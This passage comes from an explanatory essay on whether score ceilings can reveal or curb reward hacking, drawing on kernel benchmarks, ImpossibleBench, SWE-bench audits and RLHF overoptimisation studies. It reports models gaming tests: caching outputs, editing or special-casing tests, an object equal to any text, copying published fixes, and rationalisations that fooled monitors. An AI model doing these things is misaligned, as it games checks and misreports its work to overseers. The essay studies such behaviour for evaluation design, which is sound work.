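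Early versions of one kernel appeared more than 1,000 times faster than PyTorch. The benchmark reused the same memory addresses for its inputs, so the agent had saved the output and returned it whenever it saw the same address again. After Luo and colleagues banned this and similar tricks, the final kernel was about 93 times faster than PyTorch.

Another of their kernels averaged 1,101 times faster than the PyTorch program, and was 5,366 times faster on some inputs. They present this speedup as genuine. The kernel scores the words or word fragments in a text and selects the best 2,048. If the text has 2,048 or fewer, it has to select all of them, so the kernel skips the scoring, while the PyTorch program still calculates every score.

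This is a legitimate shortcut, because the output is correct for any text of that length. But nobody on the team reviewed the kernel code, so the case that the speedup is genuine rests on the benchmark's correctness tests and the rules the team gave the agents. Even so, 1,101 is larger than the figure that exposed the earlier hack, so no single cutoff could reject that hack and accept this speedup.

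Speedup depends on how slow the reference program is. In NVIDIA's benchmark, speedup over PyTorch was almost uncorrelated with distance from the hardware limit. A kernel could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum runtime. A separate hardware limit for each problem avoids this dependence, provided the limit is correct.

### When the limit is wrong

The limit can be so strict that a kernel beats it without cheating. NVIDIA's software calculates its limits from the shapes of the inputs (how many rows and columns a matrix has, for example) and ignores their values. If most of the values are zero or repeat in a pattern, a kernel might be able to skip calculations that the software counted. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The kernel that skips scoring for short texts avoids work without cheating, but a limit that counted all the reference program's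 arithmetic would include the scores it skips. Under the cliff, a kernel that used this shortcut to beat such a limit would earn −1, while one that did the unnecessary arithmetic could earn almost 1.

A limit can also be too loose. The formula assumes that the chip always runs at full speed, but a real chip may slow down to save power or avoid overheating. It may also have too little fast memory to hold all the data it needs, so it must fetch some more than once. The best possible honest kernel is then slower than the calculated limit, and a hack can appear faster than any honest kernel without beating the limit. The 10% margin that Hari and colleagues allowed for measurement noise leaves a little more room for hacks.

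The right limit can also depend on the rules of the task. In Lin and colleagues' classification, the most common hack was using less precise numbers without permission, although they allow lower precision on some problems if the results stay accurate enough. Hari and colleagues calculated their limits for 16-bit arithmetic, even though the inputs and outputs were 32-bit, because optimised kernels might use the faster format. Designers therefore have to decide which kinds of arithmetic are legitimate before they can use the chip's speed at them to set a limit.

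Gao and colleagues write that no real implementation can beat their limit. But they say a time that appears to beat it could come from a poorly calculated limit, an exploit in the measurement, or a gap in their model of the chip. Only the exploit would be cheating, which is a good reason to investigate before penalising the result.

Investigation may not produce a clear answer either. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from ETH Zurich, included a task that involved searching a long list for a match. The agents could read the code that generated practice inputs, which always put the only match in the same part of the list. Twelve final programs searched that part first. This was a sensible way to exploit the data the agents had seen, but the programs gave wrong answers when there was an earlier match. They failed the final test because it used a different,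 hidden generator that always included an earlier match. A hardware limit could not have distinguished these programs from one that had found a valid shortcut.

### Staying just above the limit

The ETH Zurich benchmark uses hardware limits, along with a test for implausible speedups and a scan of the source code for suspicious operations, to flag submissions for manual inspection. Together, these checks flagged only 54 of 10,633 graded submissions.

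That figure is low partly because of other defences. The benchmark times programs on fresh inputs, so a saved answer fails the correctness check. When Budanaz and colleagues used fixed inputs, one program scored a speedup of 5,309 by saving its result. On new inputs, it was only 20 times faster than the baseline. The benchmark's speedup score has no ceiling, so without the other defences the 5,309 would have counted in full.

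A policy could keep a saved answer under a ceiling by adding a delay. In the example with a limit of 50 and a baseline of 100, a program could fetch its saved answer almost immediately, pause until 51, and score 0.98. Yang and colleagues hide the limits from the agents they test, partly to stop the agents from tuning their programs to the scoring formula. This makes it harder to aim just above the limit, but an agent could still estimate the limit if it had the chip's published speeds.

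One agent in the ETH Zurich tests deliberately slowed its programs down, but it did so to find the hidden size of the test inputs, not to avoid a ceiling. The scoring tool returned only a speedup, so the agent submitted programs that paused for a time calculated from the hidden size, planning to work out the size from the reported speedup. This didn't help, because the final test used different inputs, and the agent's final program was about as fast as the baseline.

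## Can a ceiling be built into a test?

Most tasks have no physical limit like the one on a kernel's runtime, but a test's design can still keep the highest honest score below 100%. Some authors deliberately include checks that contradict the instructions, like the two in the coding task. Others use a partly random answer key. Authors also make mistakes that cause correct work to fail. A score above the honest maximum is suspicious in all these cases, but is much stronger evidence of cheating in some than in others.

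### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in two coding benchmarks so that no program can both pass them and follow the instructions. The honest pass rate is therefore zero, so the share of tasks that a model passes is its cheating rate.

The two benchmarks are LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A "one-off" change alters the expected result of a single test. For example, one puzzle requires a program that counts the numbers in a range that meet certain conditions. The correct count for one input is 2, but the changed test requires 3. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result, so the tests also contradict each other.

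The language model Claude Sonnet 4 made these changes, and some didn't work. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran the changed tests on the original programmer's fix and on the unfixed code, both of which should fail. They removed the tasks where either one passed, which were 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't do the same for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions. The final sets have 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench puzzles, each in both versions.

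The eight models tested came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. They could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times with feedback on what had failed. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the task.

GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only three of the 103 one-off puzzles (2.9%). More capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

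Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the exact test input, or that counted its own calls and gave a different answer the second time. GPT-5 once created a value that counted as equal to any text, which let it pass both of two contradictory tests.

The score can expose these tricks even if nobody recognises them. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models as monitors to read transcripts of successful cheating. The monitors caught 86–89% of it on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. One task was to stop Django, a web framework, from using outdated names for two database settings. Claude Opus 4.1 made its code prefer an outdated name, as the changed test required, and called this backward compatibility. The monitor accepted this explanation, but the pass still counted as cheating.

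### Is the honest score really zero?

Whether a pass counts as cheating depends partly on the instructions. Zhong and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions on the conflicting puzzles. Under the two loosest, GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, both passed more than 85% of the puzzles, and GPT-5 reached 92%. The strictest version, which required the models to stop if a test was flawed, reduced the pass rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

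The loosest version asked for a program that followed the specification and passed all the tests. No program could do both, so a model that passed the tests had followed half of the request, which is arguably not cheating. This ambiguity can't be the main explanation for the high rates, because they stayed above 85% when the next version dropped the demand to pass the tests. But the honest maximum is only clearly zero if the instructions say that the specification takes priority.

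The prompt mattered less on SWE-bench. Looser instructions raised GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs written to handle unexpected tests, so a pass is weaker evidence of cheating when the tests are hidden. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them, but it didn't stop other kinds of cheating. Letting models report a faulty task and quit reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

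The quality check on the SWE-bench tasks could also have let some broken ones through. It only required the changed tests to fail on both the original fix and the unfixed code, and a test file that crashes before testing anything would also meet that requirement. If the file can't be passed even by cheating, the honest maximum is still zero, but the task makes cheating look rarer than it is.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used the impossible tasks to measure how training changed gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Training it in coding environments where cheating earned reward raised its pass rate on the impossible puzzles from 3% to 38%. Other copies of the model, which they had first trained to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, also learned to cheat on the coding tasks.

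Anthropic tests newer models on its own impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged cheating. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. These 2026 models still cheated on impossible tasks, but their rates aren't directly comparable with those from ImpossibleBench, which uses different problems.

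### Random answer keys

An author can also limit the honest score by asking questions with several correct answers and accepting only one, chosen at random. For example, a question might ask for a prime number between 24 and 36. Both 29 and 31 are correct, and the author tosses a coin to decide which goes in the key. A model that knows both answers but hasn't seen the key will match it half the time. If every question has two correct answers like this, the highest score an honest model can average is 50%.

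Honest models will sometimes beat 50% by luck, so a score slightly above it means little. With *n* questions, the chance that an honest model matches at least *x* of the keys is at most

P(*X* ≥ *x*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) / 2ⁿ, summed over *i* from *x* to *n*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* questions out of *n*. The probability is the same as that of getting at least *x* heads in *n* fair coin tosses. A score of 60 or more out of 100 has a probability of about 2.8%, which is suspicious but not conclusive. A score of 600 or more out of 1,000 has a probability of less than one in a billion, so the model, or somebody who trained it, has almost certainly had access to the key.

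A low score is much less informative. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) points out that a valid probability of this kind doesn't show how large a leak the test could have detected. A weaker model, like a slow kernel, has more room to cheat below the ceiling. On 1,000 questions, a designer who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm would flag any score of 527 or more. If a model knows every correct answer, a leak of 6% of the keys raises its average score above that threshold. A model that knows only 60% of the answers scores about 300 honestly, so about a third of the keys would have to leak.

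*DyePack* (2025) avoids some of this problem by planting special questions in a test before it is released. Each planted question contains one of several triggers, and each trigger has its own randomly chosen answer. A model that has trained on the leaked test may have learned to give the planted answer when it sees the trigger, while other models can match it only by chance. The paper derives exact formulas for how often that happens. With ten triggers and ten equally likely answers for each, a model that has never seen the test would match five or more about once in 600 tries. General ability doesn't help with the planted questions, so a leak is no harder to detect in a weak model than in a strong one.

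These methods detect only cheating that involves access to the key. A model that looks up both primes online instead of working them out still has only a 50% chance of matching the key.

### Ceilings that nobody intended

Some tests have a maximum below 100% because they contain mistakes. SWE-bench marks a model's code with hidden tests that programmers originally wrote to check their own fixes, so a test may require something that isn't in the description given to the model.

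In 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen SWE-bench tasks and keep 500 they judged sound, called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these, which o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, and others checked for features that the task description did not mention.

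If no correct solution could pass those 82 tasks, the highest score possible without cheating would be 418 out of 500, or about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the overall score gave no sign of cheating.

The individual tasks did reveal a problem, because GPT-5.2 solved the 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django might have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI concluded that the model had seen information about the fix during training. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of other tasks or their solutions from memory.

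Remembering edit_only isn't obviously cheating. Knowing how Django works is part of being a good Django programmer, and the model didn't tamper with anything. A ceiling would treat this knowledge like a stolen answer.

### Does 80.3% prove cheating?

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which suggests that the highest honest score is about 70%, roughly ten points below the best model's score.

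But "broken" includes tasks whose tests are too lax. A correct solution can still pass these tests, as can an incomplete one, so these tasks don't lower the honest maximum. OpenAI ran two reviews, one by AI agents with a researcher's final judgment and one by software engineers. The table gives the maximum that each review implies, with and without the tasks whose main problem was lax tests.

| Review | Share of tasks counted as impossible | Implied honest maximum |
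|---|---|---|
| Agents and researcher, all broken tasks | 27.4% | 72.6% |
| Agents and researcher, without lax tests | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Engineers, all broken tasks | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Engineers, without lax tests | 24.7% | 75.3% |

Removing the lax tests brings the two reviews much closer together, but 80.3% is still above both maximums, by 26 to 36 tasks. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That would put the honest maximum between 76% and 85%, so 80.3% might not be over the ceiling.

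All these figures assume that correct solutions never pass an overly strict test, but some do. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests required a function named get_annotation, which the description didn't mention. A programmer could easily choose that name by chance. Suppose a model solves 95% of the sound tasks on SWE-bench Pro, and a quarter of all the tasks are too strict or misleading. The model would reach 80.3% without cheating if it passed just over a third of the flawed tasks.

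A later repair of the benchmark gives some idea of how realistic this is. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In one group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every combination of model and software they had tried on the old version had failed the same 18. At least one combination had passed each of the other nine, a third of the group, despite the faulty instructions. Any single model probably passed fewer than nine, and some of the passes may not have been honest.

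The defects also differ in kind. Only 15 of the 480 defective tasks had instructions that contradicted the tests, as ImpossibleBench's tasks do. Another 56 were made easier, because the instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests missed part of the work. The largest group, 247 tasks, had problems with the grading software or its set-up. Subtracting all 480 would give an absurdly low honest maximum of 34%.

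Lax tests can also raise scores without any cheating. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests on a coding benchmark, and Claude 4.5 Opus's score fell from 74.4% to 58.0%. This suggests that the original tests had accepted many faulty solutions.

So a score of 80.3% shows that either the model passed some tasks the auditors thought were impossible, or the auditors overestimated how many were impossible, but it doesn't prove cheating.

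### What the transcripts showed

Models did cheat on SWE-bench Pro, but the evidence comes from records of what they did. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from a project's history of changes.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language models to review passing attempts. They counted an attempt as a violation only if they found evidence of a specific trick, of intent, and of an effect (or intended effect) on the grade. They compared each company's models on tasks that all of its tested models had passed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had violations on 36 of 49 such tasks (73%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 71 of 104 (68%). Newer models had far lower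 rates, with violations on 4 of 36 tasks for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0 of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is rough because the models ran under different conditions, including different access to the internet and to project histories.

Most of this cheating might never produce an impossible score, because models also copy solutions to problems they could have solved themselves. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published fixes from GitHub, a code-hosting site, on 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked access to GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, so about two-thirds of the copied solutions had added nothing to its score.

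Figures from the coding company Cursor fit this pattern, although they come second-hand from a blog post by Hyrax (2026), a software vendor. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Closing off the web and the project histories reduced its score from 87.1% to 73.0%, a much smaller drop than the 63% might suggest. The lower score is still above 70%, so the simple estimate of the honest maximum was probably too low, or the model had memorised some fixes from training.

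### Using these limits in training

People can investigate an unusual benchmark score, but a training reward updates the model automatically. Designers would therefore have to meet stricter conditions before using any of these limits as a reward ceiling.

ImpossibleBench has the clearest limit, since no honest attempt can pass, but its pass-or-fail scoring makes a flat cap useless. With the ceiling at zero, honest failures and successful cheats would all score zero, giving GRPO no training signal. A penalty would discourage cheating, but an honest attempt would still score no higher than doing nothing. Designers would have to mix impossible tasks with ordinary ones or give partial credit, as in the coding task.

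Designers would also have to stop the policy from telling the two kinds of task apart, or it could learn to cheat only on ordinary tasks, where cheating still earns full marks. A conflicting change is easy to spot because the tests contradict each other. One-off changes are harder to spot because the policy has to work out the right answer before it can notice that the test is wrong. But if the changed test happens to be right, a penalty would punish a correct solution. Designers therefore need a trusted solution to check each change against, which the LiveCodeBench puzzles don't have.

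Random keys have a different problem because a single match can't show whether a policy was honest. A policy that answers 29 when the key is 29 may have read the key or guessed correctly. The ceiling applies only to the average over many questions, so designers would have to penalise a whole batch of answers without knowing which ones were dishonest. They would also have to leave a margin above 50% for lucky guesses made honestly.

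The key also has to be set by a new coin toss for each attempt. If the key for the prime question is always 29 and never 31, training will teach the policy to answer 29 every time. The policy would then score far above 50% without having seen the key, and the ceiling would penalise it for learning the rewarded answer. With a new toss each time, a policy that matches the key much more than half the time must be getting information from the grading system, provided that the coin is fair and the policy can't predict it.

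Accidental faults are the least suitable basis for a ceiling. A maximum of 70% for a whole benchmark doesn't determine the right reward for one attempt at one task, so designers would need to know which tasks are impossible. If they had penalised every pass on the 27 tasks with faulty instructions, they might have punished honest solutions to the nine of those tasks that models had already passed.

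Finding the faults also takes a lot of work. Dan and colleagues used two AI-assisted audits, and 23 engineers then spent 404 hours reviewing the flagged tasks. After that work, designers can repair or discard the faulty tasks instead of setting a ceiling for them. Each of the 642 tasks remaining in the repaired benchmark has been solved by at least one leading model, and the best system scores 99.4%. Honest work can now apparently earn full marks, so no score would be high enough to reveal cheating.

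## What happens when a learned reward score is capped?

No automatic test can show whether a reply is helpful or a summary reads well. To train a language model on qualities like these, developers use a reward model, a separate neural network that predicts which replies people would prefer. Its scores have no known legitimate maximum where developers could set a ceiling, so they have to look for the point where a higher score stops meaning a better reply.

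### Scores without full marks

Developers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. If reply A scores *a* and reply B scores *b*, the usual formula for the model's prediction is

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. If it scores 3 points higher, the chance is 95%. Adding 100 to every score would leave these predictions unchanged, so a score of 5 means little on its own.

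Unlike a perfect score in the coding task, a high score from a learned reward model also doesn't prove cheating. A reply that scores 8 might be unusually good, or it might exploit a flaw in the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how well a chatbot serves its users. Its discussion of overoptimisation mentions stock phrases such as "Certainly!"

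Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can push such a score before quality drops. Human labels are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, trained policies on the proxy scores, and tracked both scores. As training continued, the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it fitted the formula

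gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. By this formula, the gold score returns to its starting level when *d* reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, so the peak found for one reward model doesn't carry over to another.

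Gao, Schulman and Hilton also tried a KL penalty, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. It had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Capping a proxy score where true quality peaks makes sense only if there is a peak, and there may not be one. If a proxy score were always the true score plus 3, it would rank every reply correctly and pushing it up would do no harm. Wahi (2026) makes this point in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* and describes other work in which true quality can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

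### Locating the turning point

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for the reward score at which quality starts to fall, which they call the proxy point, and built a training method around it.

The researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. They used two scores as rewards. One measured how closely the model's wording matched the line a person had written. The other was 1 if a classifier judged that the model's line had the same intent as the person's, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. A separate evaluation score, which combined six other measures of wording and variety, stood in for true quality.

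To find the proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues trained policies on one reward at a time and plotted the evaluation score against that reward. The score rose and then fell for both rewards. But the two rewards are correlated, so the best value of one depends on the other. The researchers therefore fitted a curved surface to the data from all ten runs and used its highest point. That point, which no single run had necessarily reached, was 0.23 for wording and 0.48 for intent.

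All of this depends on a second measure that the designers trust more than the reward, because the reward keeps rising on both sides of the proxy point and so can't reveal it. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest pausing training occasionally to ask human evaluators. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests, because a high reward-model score is not enough.

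The second measure in this experiment was artificial. The researchers chose it because it would reveal overoptimisation, not because it reflected what people like. The results therefore show that the method can find and use a peak, but not that it improved the conversations.

### Holding the score at the limit

Once they had the proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues kept the scores there using Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable weights on each reward. Training raises a reward's weight when the policy's average score is below the proxy point and lowers it when the average is above.

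For example, if the average intent score is 0.40, below the target of 0.48, the weight on that score goes up and training pushes harder to raise it. If the average reaches 0.55, the weight goes down. In one version of the method, the weight can't fall below zero, so the policy merely stops being rewarded for intent. In another, the weight can become negative, and training then pushes the score back down.

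The researchers compared several versions with ordinary training. All of them used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO.

| Version | Aim of training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | Maximise both scores, with a KL penalty | Worse than the best two |
| At least | Stay close to the starting model, with both scores at or above their proxy points | Among the best two |
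| Exactly | Stay close to the starting model, with both scores at their proxy points | Slightly the best at the end |
| At most | Maximise both scores without going over the proxy points | Worse than the best two |
| Fixed penalty | Minimise the squared distance from each proxy point | Worse than the best two |

The "at most" version is the closest to a reward ceiling. It kept both scores under the limits but did worse on the evaluation, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The two best versions also had a different main goal, staying close to the starting model, so their success can't be credited to the limit alone.

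The location of the limit mattered. When the researchers set the targets for the "exactly" version 10% too low, the policy improved quickly but levelled off at a lower evaluation score. Setting them 10% too high led to overoptimisation. In practice, a designer would have to locate the proxy point fairly precisely, and might have to repeat this for every new reward model.

These limits apply to the policy's average score, not to each reply, so a policy could meet the target with some replies that exploit the reward model and others that score badly. But sometimes only an average limit makes sense. For example, each line gets an intent score of 0 or 1, so no single line can score 0.48.

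The fixed penalty doesn't account for this difference. A line with the right intent is 0.52 from the target, and one with the wrong intent is 0.48 from it. If training applies the squared penalty line by line, it slightly favours the wrong intent. This may be one reason the fixed penalty did worse, though Moskovitz and colleagues don't discuss it.

### The same score can hide different quality

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) later tested constrained PPO with larger models. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model and three smaller proxies. Constrained PPO kept the proxy score near its limit, as intended, but the gold score continued to change.

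This can happen because many different replies get the same proxy score. A policy's replies can keep changing, for better or worse, while its average score stays the same. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone may not show when overoptimisation begins.

Their explanation is that reward models make more mistakes on unfamiliar text. They sorted replies by whether every token was plausible in its position, given the reward model's training data. The proxy reward model picked the better of two replies 75.9% of the time when the replies passed this check, and 58.1% when they didn't. The policies produced more unfamiliar replies as training went on. A ceiling limits how high a reply can score, but an unfamiliar reply can still score below it.

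Dai and colleagues' own method penalises unfamiliar tokens instead of high scores. In their tests, it reached the highest gold score, and the gold score kept rising along with the proxy score.

### A fixed ceiling and a gradual one

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested limits on the reward score each reply could receive. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO on general requests. Their reward model agreed with the recorded preferences about 70% of the time.

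Without a limit, the policy learned to write text that the reward model scored highly but a reader wouldn't like. In one of the paper's examples, from a similar run on other data, a user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compared with that of a trip to Las Vegas. The policy wrote at length about beaches and snorkelling but never compared the prices.

In one experiment, Fu and colleagues capped the reward at 5, so a reply scoring *r* earned min(*r*, 5). Over two passes through the training data, capping the reward reduced overoptimisation, and lower caps led to lower proxy scores but better replies. A stronger KL penalty had a similar effect. They report these results as training curves, without final figures.

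Their preferred method has a gradual limit instead of a sharp one. It subtracts the score of a reference reply, which the starting model wrote for the same prompt, and puts the difference through an S-shaped function called a sigmoid:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r* − *r*ref))

This is the same formula that the reward model uses to predict preferences, so the reward is the predicted chance that people would prefer the new reply to the reference. A reply that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5. Scoring 2 points higher earns 0.88 and scoring 4 points higher earns 0.98, so the second 2 points add about a quarter as much as the first 2. The reward approaches 1 but never reaches it. By default, Fu and colleagues averaged this reward over ten reference replies, but a single reference reply worked about as well.

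They compared this method with several others after one pass through the data. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each policy's replies against those of the starting model. The win rates in the table are adjusted for length, because judges tend to favour longer replies. The last column is a separate quality score out of 10.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
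| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped around its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid of score minus reference | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The differences are very large, but they compare the policies at the end of training, not at their best. Fu and colleagues say that the sigmoid did little to improve a policy's best version. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, so exactly when training stopped mattered less. A designer with a reliable second measure could have stopped the uncapped training before it collapsed.

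The judge seems reasonably trustworthy here, at least for the sigmoid. In later experiments with a different judge, two of the authors rated 200 pairs of replies. One preferred the policy's reply in 70.0% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, compared with 68.5% for the judge. They weren't independent reviewers, and they rated only replies from the sigmoid method.

### Why did one bounded reward fail?

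Clipping also limits the reward, yet it did no better than having no limit at all. Fu and colleagues don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the ceiling moved. Clipping kept each reward within one standard deviation of the running mean, so it limited the reward at any given moment but not over the whole of training. With a standard deviation of 1, the ceiling is 2 when the mean is 1, and 7 once the policy has pushed the mean up to 6.

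The fixed ceiling of 5 and the sigmoid don't have this problem. The sigmoid compares each reply with a reference reply from the starting model, which stays the same. The reference also adjusts for prompts where high scores are easy to get. When the researchers used a sigmoid without a reference, the results were substantially worse.

Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum is harder to explain, since that limit moves too. Rescaling may have made the reward smaller, so that the KL penalty mattered more. If the scores so far have ranged from −10 to 10, each extra point adds only 0.05 to the reward, while the penalty for drifting from the starting model stays the same size. The effect would be like that of the stronger KL penalty that Fu and colleagues tested separately. This explanation would also be consistent with the second pass through the data, where quality fell under rescaling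 but held up under the sigmoid.

The sigmoid also shrinks the reward. An extra point adds at most 0.25, and at a lead of 4 points it adds less than 0.02. So some of the sigmoid's success may come from a relatively stronger KL penalty rather than from the ceiling.

Fu and colleagues' own explanation involves the critic, the second network that PPO trains to predict rewards. Very large rewards are hard to predict, and bad predictions make the policy change erratically. They prove that when every step's reward stays between −1 and 1, the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. They used γ = 0.999, which makes the limit a million, too loose to explain much. A tighter limit follows from the fact that the sigmoid reward arrives only once, at the end of a reply, and lies between 0 and 1. Its variance therefore can't exceed 0.25 before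 the KL penalty is added.

A capped reward also has to increase with improvements in the range where the reward model is accurate. Fu and colleagues found that the model's predictions matched the judge's verdicts up to a predicted win rate of about 80%, and became less reliable above that. They also tested a steeper sigmoid, shifted so that it rose most sharply at 3 points above the reference. The policy improved slowly at first and then started reward hacking, even though the reward could never exceed 1. About 90% of that reward comes from raising a reply's lead over the reference from 2 points to 4, where the predicted win rate is already 88% to 98% and the reward model is less reliable.

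The log-sigmoid is the closest method in the table to a smooth flat cap, because its reward rises almost in step with the score and then levels off. It prevented the collapse but left the policy slightly worse than the starting model by the adjusted win rate. Fu and colleagues centred it on the 85th percentile of the reference scores, so it levels off later than the ordinary sigmoid. It also has no lower limit, so very bad replies can still produce large negative rewards. Either difference might explain its weaker result.

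### A smaller effect under GRPO

Fu and colleagues compared the raw score and the sigmoid again, using four models and several training algorithms. Under PPO, the sigmoid clearly helped three of the four models. With Gemma2-9B, for example, the win rate fell to zero with the raw score but stayed stable with the sigmoid.

Under GRPO, which has no critic, the benefit was much smaller. Both Gemma models were fairly stable with either reward. When Llama3.1-8B was trained on the raw score, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52%, while with the sigmoid it ended near 62%. Qwen3-4B did slightly better with the raw score, at 84% against 81%. A simpler method that trains directly on the human comparisons, without a reward model, beat both rewards for Llama3.1-8B, at about 74%.

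Fu and colleagues think this supports their explanation that the sigmoid works mainly by stabilising the critic. But GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which can undo a gradual limit. Suppose four replies score 3, 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference.

| Lead over the reference | Sigmoid reward | Advantage with raw score | Advantage with sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | −1.34 | −1.64 |
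| 4 | 0.982 | −0.45 | +0.04 |
| 5 | 0.993 | +0.45 | +0.68 |
| 6 | 0.998 | +1.34 | +0.92 |

The sigmoid rewards are almost identical, but dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies the differences again. The reply with the highest score still gets a large positive advantage. A flat cap at 3 would give all four replies the same reward.

The same division would cancel any gain from making rewards smaller relative to the KL penalty, at least in the usual form of GRPO, where the penalty is separate from the reward. The weaker results under GRPO therefore fit both the critic explanation and the KL explanation.

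### Rare but enormous errors

There is also a theoretical reason to limit rewards. Fu and colleagues cite *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) for the finding that a KL penalty can fail when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than they would be under a bell curve.

Suppose the true quality of the starting model's replies follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores 99% of them correctly. The rest get at least 1 extra point by mistake, and the chance of an error larger than *t* is 0.01/*t*². An error above 1,000 points then occurs once in 100 million replies.

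A policy that produces such replies 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.13, because 99% of its replies are the same as before. Rarer, larger errors can raise the reward further with a smaller penalty. Errors above a million points occur once in 100 trillion replies, but producing them in just 0.01% of replies adds at least 100 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.002. Average quality hardly changes. However strong the KL penalty is, a sufficiently extreme error can outweigh it.

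If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, this strategy would achieve very little. An error that occurs once in 100 million replies would be about 5.6 points, so producing it 1% of the time would add less than 0.06 points to the average.

A flat cap removes the incentive to exploit rare scoring errors, as it did for the cleaning robot's software bug. With a cap of 2, a model that triggers a million-point error in 1% of its replies gains only about 0.02 in average reward. Any reward with an upper limit has this effect, whether the limit is sharp or gradual.

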